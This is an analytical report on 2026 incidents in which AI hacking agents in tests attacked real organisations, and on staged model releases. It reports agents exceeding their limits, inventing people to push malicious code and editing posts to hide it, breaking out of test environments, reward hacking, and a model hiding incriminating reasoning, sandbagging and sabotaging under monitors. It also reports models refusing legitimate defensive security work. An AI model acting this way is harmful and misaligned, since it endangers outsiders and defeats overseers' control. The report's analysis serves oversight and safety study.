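UK AISI deliberately gave the models internet access because real attackers have it and the models needed it to download tools. Its incident therefore didn't involve an escape. The testers had also turned off the developers' hacking filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

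In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

A security monitor flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut down all the runs within about an hour. Pinsent Masons reported that AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre the same day. AISI also worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted. It found no lasting harm, but noted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

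Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Meta had seen similar escapes in internal testing, and CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

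### The bill by payer

Only the developers have published figures for what the incidents cost them, and even those are incomplete.

| Payer | What it spent or lost | Known amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Investigation | 3 million GPU hours, worth roughly $4–15 million |
| OpenAI | Pause in some training | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer |
| OpenAI | New monitoring | Roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models |
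| OpenAI | The research model and others derived from it | All training and use stopped |
| Anthropic | Pauses in hacking tests and riskier training; transcript searches; new monitoring | Several weeks for the training |
| Hugging Face | Staff time, outside specialists, rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, exposed code and data | Not disclosed |
| Organisations that Anthropic's models attacked | Data, credentials, a deleted account, repairs | Not disclosed |
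| Owners of other accounts OpenAI's agents used | Unauthorised use, checks and repairs | Four accounts on four services; cost not disclosed |
| Open-source maintainers and GitHub | Time spent rejecting code and removing what agents left behind | Not disclosed |

OpenAI used AI agents to search more than 7 billion logs for signs of what had happened. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, asked three experts what 3 million hours on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, would cost. The price depends on the type of chip, but about $7 million seemed a safe guess. OpenAI may have taken this computing time from its research budget instead of buying more, which would have delayed its research.

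Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and the cost of that stop is clearly part of the cost of the incident. The cost of the two-week pause in training is harder to assign, because OpenAI was also responding to evidence that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The company said that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

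OpenAI requires the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for it, so at first the cost falls on the company and its investors. Monitoring still looks cheap compared with the investigation, which probably cost $7 million. At 20% of compute costs, that amount would pay for monitoring $35 million worth of model use.

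*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Most of the cost of that effort shouldn't be attributed to these incidents, because it began in April, before Anthropic knew about any of them.

Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents, which had been running with their filters off. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which took them time. The staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, including Anthropic's, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. This slowed the defence, and the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model they could run on their own machines.

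OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users and helped the company improve its defences. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned paying any outsider in its main accounts of the incidents. Liability law partly determines what outsiders are owed, but victims must know about the harm and who caused it before they can make a claim.

A developer has less reason to be careful when victims don't notice harm or can't trace it to the developer. In the pilot example, a developer with a rival ran the pilot only if it bore more than about 31% of the harm. If it is legally required to pay in full but victims notice and trace only one incident in four, it bears 25% on average and skips the pilot. Such a developer also has less reason to take precautions during a test. Anthropic notified organisations that had noticed nothing, which gave them a chance to ask for compensation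 that they would not otherwise have had.

### Bad containment or badly behaved models

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its makers intend. The models had been told that there was no internet, so they mistook real companies for part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and thought that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that would have interfered with the task.

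The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it kept acting outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the stronger signs. It gave up its original route only when a message told it outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

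Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but treated the attack as permitted. In replays, it acted against the target 69% of the time. A notice on the target's system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those replays involved only reading. A direct instruction from the operator stopped the behavior completely. This supports the operational explanation, since one more line in the prompt might have prevented the attack.

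Anthropic was encouraged in July that the internal research model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been partly luck.

Tasks that a model can't finish or abandon seem to make this behaviour more likely. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work. When researchers gave the internal research model a way to quit without penalty, it quit in every replay soon after finding that its target was gone.

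OpenAI's data also suggest that impossible tasks contributed to the rule-breaking. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. But impossible tasks aren't the whole explanation, because some agents in the UK test broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

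Training may also have taught the models to behave this way. OpenAI found that its research model had sometimes earned rewards for getting round the limits of its training tasks, and that it probed its surroundings more often as one training run went on. Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked outside companies. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning of Mythos 5.

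The open internet connection let Anthropic's models reach outsiders, and the models' reasoning explains what they did next. Anthropic believes that a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four of its incidents. OpenAI's agents, however, had no direct internet access and found their own way out. As models get better at hacking, containment will increasingly depend on whether they try to escape.

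### Why the incidents give no accident rate

These case reports prove that a model can attack outsiders during a test without being asked to, and that both the tester and the victim can fail to notice. They can also reveal a cause nobody had thought of, such as a quit command that doesn't work. But they can't show how often such accidents happen.

The rate of incidents per run varies widely. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Adding the fourth incident and dividing by all 481 million transcripts gives about one in 69 million, but many of those transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking. In the UK test, agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%.

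The UK figure comes from a single task with open internet access, so it isn't a general rate either. The rate varied by model, at 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

The number of incidents is uncertain too. Anthropic's first search missed one, and other testers may not have searched as thoroughly or published what they found. None of these incidents caused anything like a disaster, but they are too few and too unusual to show how close the accident rate in real tests is to 17.5%, the rate at which the pilot in the earlier example lost its value.

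### What testers changed afterwards

In June, OpenAI staff let a run continue after a warning. The company now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

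Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing transcripts after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they relied on the model's written reasoning, which led them to classify everything as simulated. Monitors that check each action and can block it before it happens caught the behaviour reliably.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal the environment by default, check it before every test, have the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirm that each task has a solution. It also asks that prompts tell the model not to use the internet, instead of saying that there is no internet access, since that may be false. UK AISI used to accept internet access as a reasonable risk, and admits that it didn't reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific reason for each test that needs internet access.

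These changes make the tests less realistic. A sealed test can't show how a model would treat a real company, and Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed that its models would behave this badly. Anthropic has since built simulations of the incidents, including the hacking exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

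OpenAI's follow-up test showed a larger improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance unless there were very few runs. But by the 3/N rule, even 100 runs without an attempt would be compatible with a true attempt rate of 3%. OpenAI's newer models can also often detect when they are being tested, so Astra may have avoided the forbidden targets partly because it detected the test.

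## What staged releases revealed, from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

Staged deployment is a middle course between sealed tests and open use. Developers have published enough about four staged releases to compare them.

| Release | What the developer held back | Who had access first | How long | What ended the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | The three larger versions | Four research groups | Nine months, until the largest version came out | Little sign of misuse, and copies by other groups |
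| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | The whole model | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Nine weeks, until a public version of its successor | New misuse filters |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | The whole model | About 20 partners known to the US government | 13 days | Government approval |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | The whole model, then only its advanced hacking abilities | Staff and testers | 27 days from first warning to release | New safeguards, with advanced hacking still restricted |

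### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI's GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and the company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that performance tended to improve with size, so OpenAI could use what it learned from a smaller version to decide about releasing a larger one.

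Because OpenAI published the weights, it could change its release plans only between releases. In August, it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan to release the largest version.

Four universities and institutes studied the unreleased model under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, and arranging this access took long negotiations. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. Cornell University tested whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote. In one group, 72% of readers judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% figure doesn't describe the model's average output.

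Cornell also asked people to score, out of 10, the credibility of text from three of the versions. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said the small last increase made it more inclined to release the largest version. This reasoning from marginal risk has the weakness described earlier. The last increase was only 0.19 points, but the two increases together came to 0.84, and OpenAI had already released the 774-million version when it considered the last one.

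Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's partners in the staged release, fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and got it to write propaganda for each ideology. This confirmed that the model could be used to do harm.

They also found that defending against it would be hard. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's output, but the company estimated that a useful detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. For example, if 100 out of 10,000 articles are machine-written, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of each kind will flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so 84% of the articles it flags will be human-written.

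OpenAI monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 from people who seemed to know little about machine learning. Most of this talk was apparently prompted by press coverage, and it had declined by mid-May. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. But Solaiman and colleagues concede that well-funded groups, such as those working for governments, are much harder to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Forum monitoring was therefore a poor test for misuse by intelligence agencies, though a reasonable one for misuse by amateur spammers.

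By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided against publishing his copy after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, in part to show that it could be done. The chip company NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times as large as the biggest GPT-2. OpenAI could no longer keep the technology from anyone determined to have it by withholding the last version. By November other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

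Some observers thought GPT-2's staged release was more useful as an example than as a precaution. MIT Technology Review quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who praised the gradual process but doubted that it deserved so much fanfare. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need precedents for handling high-stakes research and had to start creating them. His argument justifies practicing staged releases even with a harmless model, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 was dangerous.

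### Mythos Preview and the repair queue

Anthropic had more direct evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In one test, it asked its models to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the pilot that followed, in which about 50 partners looked for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source groups, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

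The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, where repairs went much more slowly.

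| Serious flaws in open-source software, as of 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Findings that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reports to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Known repairs | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports went out without a check because the maintainers had asked for them directly. Only 14% of the 530 had led to a known repair. Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun and that it was probably missing some repairs. But it said that some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch.

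A laboratory test could have measured how many flaws the model finds, but probably not how long overworked volunteers take to deal with them. The pilot showed that flaws had become easy to find but were still hard to fix, which is useful to know before thousands more people start sending in reports.

Repairs were still slow nearly five months after the launch, when Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public records for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of 26,153 findings, fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer and 202 were listed as fixed. Garrity presents this as 0.8% of all findings, which is a harsh measure because maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. Of the roughly 2,300 findings that were either fixed or waiting with a maintainer, 9% were fixed, or 18% using the 421 repairs on Anthropic's own dashboard. Garrity couldn't reconcile the two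 counts. Even at the pace implied by the higher count, fixing the whole list would take about 25 years, though many of the findings are minor and some will turn out to be false.

In the records, the model also appears to overstate how serious flaws are. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check the figures against the records.

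### One model under two names

By early June, Anthropic had a successor to Mythos Preview. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project and said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

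The change came within a week, but work on the safeguards began earlier. Anthropic had planned in April to try new ones first on a less dangerous Opus model, and it doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was simply being cautious about unfinished work in its 2 June statement or later lowered its standard to meet a launch date.

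Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. On Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers check each conversation and pass most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing partners at first, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic said that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that they sometimes caught harmless requests. Outsiders in a reward programme had spent more than 1,000 hours on attacks without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. However, UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

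The new arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June the US government issued an export-control order that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that if recalling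 a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, it would stop nearly all releases by leading developers.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted ordinary programming work slightly more often. The 19 days without the model and the added interruptions protected against something users could apparently have done with Haiku.

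The episode showed that a company can withdraw even a very widely available model. Anthropic needed nobody's cooperation to cut off a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use.

### The two-week preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had its own model ready while Fable was offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release the model first to a small set of approved partners, the first time the US government had made such a request before a launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

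OpenAI announced the preview on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), but said the arrangement should not become the long-term default because it kept the company's best tools from users, businesses and defenders who needed them. OpenAI agreed to the preview because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

Before the preview, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a common older type, to have AI systems search for universal jailbreaks. It used the preview partly to test whether its filters would let legitimate users finish their normal work, since defensive and offensive security work can look alike at the start.

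Thirteen days with about 20 partners can give only a rough answer. If none of 20 randomly chosen organisations had a serious problem with the filters, as many as 14% of all organisations could still have one, by the same reasoning as the 3/N rule. The actual partners were trusted customers, not a random sample, so their use could show how the filters treated honest work but not how criminals would attack the filters.

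In a second part of the preview, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluated the model in Washington. Quartz (2026) reported that federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, and that OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July after the administration approved it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process a "collaborative back and forth" and said that a company with powerful models needs to be confident in its safety claims if it wants broad access.

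The preview didn't change OpenAI's main conclusion about hacking. In June, the company had said that Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, found flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers and parts of an attack, but didn't find a complete attack without help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the public release, again rated the model's hacking ability High, one level below Critical.

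Two days after that release, agents in OpenAI's own hacking tests, some of them running Sol, began breaking into Hugging Face. The preview could not have prevented this, because it covered hazards from customers' use, and OpenAI was running these agents itself.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was critical

In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company said it could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this view the night before. Under its safety framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

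- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important real systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help.
- It can plan and carry out a complete and original attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI then paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, such as using isolated test environments and limiting network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. In GPT-5.6's case, by contrast, the request came from the government.

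The next task was to replace "cannot rule out" with a firmer answer. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which models write attacks for known flaws. A perfect score shows little about how much further the ability goes, and some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with much less output. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

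Those two flaws are better evidence than the perfect score, because a model can't have memorized an answer that was never published. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. Outside testers had similar results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how Astra exploited a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database to run its own code on the server.

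On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Its explanation closely follows the first of the two conditions. The published examples cover only a handful of systems, so whether they count as "many" is a matter of judgement. OpenAI chose the interpretation that required it to do more.

OpenAI's months of studying GPT-2 had mostly reassured it. Its 25 days of studying Astra confirmed a suspected danger, but it released the model two days later. OpenAI's reason was that its safeguards had improved along with its knowledge of the danger. In its jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol, so about a fifth as many attempts succeeded. But an attacker can try again, and if attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards, including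 filters outside the model and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could be trusted with such abilities. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, reports a simulation with more than 54,000 real programming tasks from inside the company. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often with Astra as with Sol. But the overview also reports that Astra is better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

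Half as many flags could therefore mean half as much misbehaviour, or partly that the monitors detect less of it. OpenAI's evidence favours the first explanation, because the evasion appeared mostly when testers asked for it and Astra also broke fewer rules in tests of its actions. But monitoring is one of the safeguards that justified the release, and pre-release tests showed that it had become weaker in one respect.

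General users got a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking work. OpenAI planned to give more defenders, beyond its first testers, access to those abilities through a programme called Daybreak Blue. After Astra's release, OpenAI also used it to run dots, its always-on agents, and on 29 September it added a section about them to the model's safety report. An agent that works all day has many more chances to fail in a rare way than a chatbot that waits for questions, so a decision to release a model doesn't establish that every later product built on it is safe.

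### Who paid for the waiting

| Release | Developer | Partners | People without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Staff time for monitoring, detection and negotiations | Research time | Up to nine months without the larger versions; computing spent on copies |
| Mythos Preview | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations, lost sales | Staff time for checking and repairing flaws | Maintainers' time; a longer wait for the model's benefits and protection |
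| GPT-5.6 | Sales for 13 days, red-teaming, staff sent to Washington | Interrupted work while OpenAI adjusted its filters | A 13-day wait |
| Astra | Slower research and a later release | Time spent on testing | Blocked or slower security work, even after release |

Anthropic's $100 million in credits probably overstates what it gave up, because credits cost a company only the computing that customers use, and that usually costs less than the list price. In June, Anthropic priced Mythos 5 at $10 and $50 per million tokens, 40% of what it had planned to charge for Mythos Preview. The same amount of use would have sold for $40 million two months later.

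The $4 million was substantial, but small for the work it was meant to support. Divided among the roughly 2,300 open-source findings that, by Garrity's count, maintainers had fixed or had waiting, it comes to about $1,700 each. Anthropic and the security firms it worked with also helped by checking findings and writing detailed reports before sending most of them on. Still, the maintainers had no say in how many reports would arrive. Their extra work is an externality of the pilot, although many of their users gain from the repairs.

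Because OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2's larger versions, several groups spent their own time and computing power recreating them. They may have learned from the work, but part of that effort was wasted.

### Why a quiet release proves little

OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2. Either the staged release worked or the concern was unnecessary, but the evidence cannot show which, because there is no comparison case in which the same model was released to everyone at once under the same conditions. The other three releases also lack such a comparison.

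A small calculation shows how far a quiet period can take the argument. Suppose that three explanations seem equally likely before a release. The danger may be small, it may be large but held off by the stages, or it may be large with the stages doing nothing. Suppose also that the chance of a quiet first year is 95% if the danger is small or the stages hold it off, and 30% if the stages do nothing. After a quiet year, the probabilities are

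0.95/2.2 = 43%, 0.95/2.2 = 43% and 0.30/2.2 = 14%.

The lack of visible misuse that year is evidence against the view that GPT-2 was very dangerous and the staged release didn't help. It doesn't change the relative likelihood of the other two explanations, that the danger was small or that the stages worked. In November 2019, both the people who had thought GPT-2 harmless in February and those who thought the caution had worked could keep their views. If much of the misuse would have gone unseen, as with the governments OpenAI couldn't monitor, the evidence against the first view is weaker.

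The closest comparison for a staged release is a similar model released without the same restrictions. For GPT-2, these were the copies and larger models that other groups published in the second half of 2019. OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse, which suggests the danger was small, at least in the short run. But these models came out after months of public warnings, so they don't show what would have happened if OpenAI had suddenly released the full model in February.

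The closest comparison for Mythos Preview is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI made publicly available while Anthropic restricted access to its own model. *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* reports that UK AISI gave both models a set of 95 hacking puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level ones and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference too small to rank them. If a model equally capable of hacking was already publicly available and no wave of attacks followed, the restriction on Mythos Preview may have prevented little.

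Two things weaken this comparison. First, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, which are more realistic than the puzzles. Second, GPT-5.5 was sold with its filters on, so a lack of attacks through it doesn't show what would happen with an unfiltered model. A real test would vary the schedule of access while keeping ability and filters the same.

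Anthropic could have built part of such a test into its second round in June, but there were too few organisations for a reliable result. It could have admitted the 150 new organisations in random order, 75 at once and 75 six months later, and counted successful break-ins in both groups. If 10% of organisations normally suffered a serious break-in in six months and early access halved that rate, the expected difference would be only about four organisations, which could easily arise by chance. Detecting that effect reliably would take roughly 430 organisations in each group. Measuring how quickly organisations find and fix their flaws would be easier, because each would supply many results. But it would still be hard to justify making a water company wait for the sake of an experiment.

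We know without a comparison case that the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was real and that its developers have patched it. It is uncertain how much of that benefit came from restricting access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla could have fixed its 271 flaws just as well if everyone had received the model on the same day. The restriction helped only with flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and exploited before Mozilla's fixes reached its users, and nobody knows how many of those there were.

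### Unequal access

A restricted pilot protects some people before others, and the developer or the government chooses who comes first. Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. By June it had given about 200 access, which is about one in a thousand even if only 200,000 need them.

Access also depended on a partner's country. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of countries in the June expansion, all friendly to the United States, including Canada, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Then the export-control order cut off all foreign nationals. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for partners abroad. Any foreign partner that had moved its security work to the new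 model suddenly lost access through no fault of its own.

Anthropic replies that people can be protected without having access to the model. It chose partners whose software many others depend on, and estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, a school in a country with no Glasswing partner gets the repair too. This answer is good for software that updates itself, but much weaker for software that an organisation wrote for its own use, which no partner will ever examine. It also fails for old devices. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* quotes a commenter who worried about hundreds of millions of embedded devices that owners can't easily upgrade and that will run flawed programs more or less forever.

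The GPT-5.6 preview raised a different complaint, because the government had a say in who got access. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback. Critics warned that without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour some companies over others. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". OpenAI defended the arrangement as brief and temporary, which turned out to be true for this model. If officials reject a customer for a two-week preview, that customer loses two weeks of access, but longer previews could give its competitors a lasting advantage.

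### Commercial advantage

Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity for it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project a "fantastic PR move" and blamed journalists for repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that the company was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

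The results from UK AISI partly support him, since GPT-5.5 did equally well on the puzzles. The large jump in the Firefox test is between an older Anthropic model and Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show how Mythos compares with competitors' models. But Mythos did better in the simulated network attacks. Anthropic's reason for withholding details is standard in computer security, where researchers usually keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that attackers don't learn of it before it is fixed. That reason applies to individual flaws but doesn't explain why the totals in Anthropic's public records don't match.

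Other sceptics suspected that Mythos Preview was too expensive to offer widely. This has some support, since its successor cost less than half as much and Anthropic still limited Fable 5 on subscription plans because it wasn't sure it had enough computing capacity. But while a capacity shortage would be a reason to charge more or limit use, it doesn't by itself explain why the company chose security teams and offered them free credits.

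In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that such announcements create buzz but thinks the caution was justified. Willison relies mainly on testimony from people with nothing to sell. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, said that AI-written reports of flaws had gone from obvious rubbish to real problems within about a month. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, was spending hours every day on reports, many of them very good. Stenberg's later experience with Mythos was less impressive. Garrity recounts that of the five flaws it reported in curl, one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were mistakes.

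A precaution can be both profitable and right, so a company's motive for taking it does little to show whether it was justified. OpenAI openly disliked the restricted preview of GPT-5.6, so the restriction can't have been its own marketing idea, although it may have enjoyed the publicity.

### Delay for defenders

OpenAI complained that the preview kept good tools from the people who protect computer systems. Attackers don't wait for permission, and defenders who can't use the best model have to find another, as Hugging Face's staff did in July.

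A restricted release gives defenders inside a pilot like Glasswing a head start. Its value depends on how much they can repair before attackers get a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months. But later that month, only 80 days after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Those 80 days were enough for a company like Mozilla to repair hundreds of flaws in its browser, but not nearly enough for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. A longer restriction would have helped the volunteers only if they had also been given more people to do the repairs.

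For defenders outside the pilot, the filters on public models matter more than the launch date. Fable 5 was open to everyone in June, but it passed most security questions to a weaker model, whether they came from a program's owner or an attacker.

Anthropic has since tried to solve this by checking the person instead of the request. In October it replaced the invitation-only pilot with three levels of access that security teams can apply for, so defenders who qualify now only have to wait for their application to be approved, not for the pilot to end. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar programme for life scientists and confirms that the newest Fable and Mythos are still one underlying model with different safeguards.

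## What company policies and laws require before release

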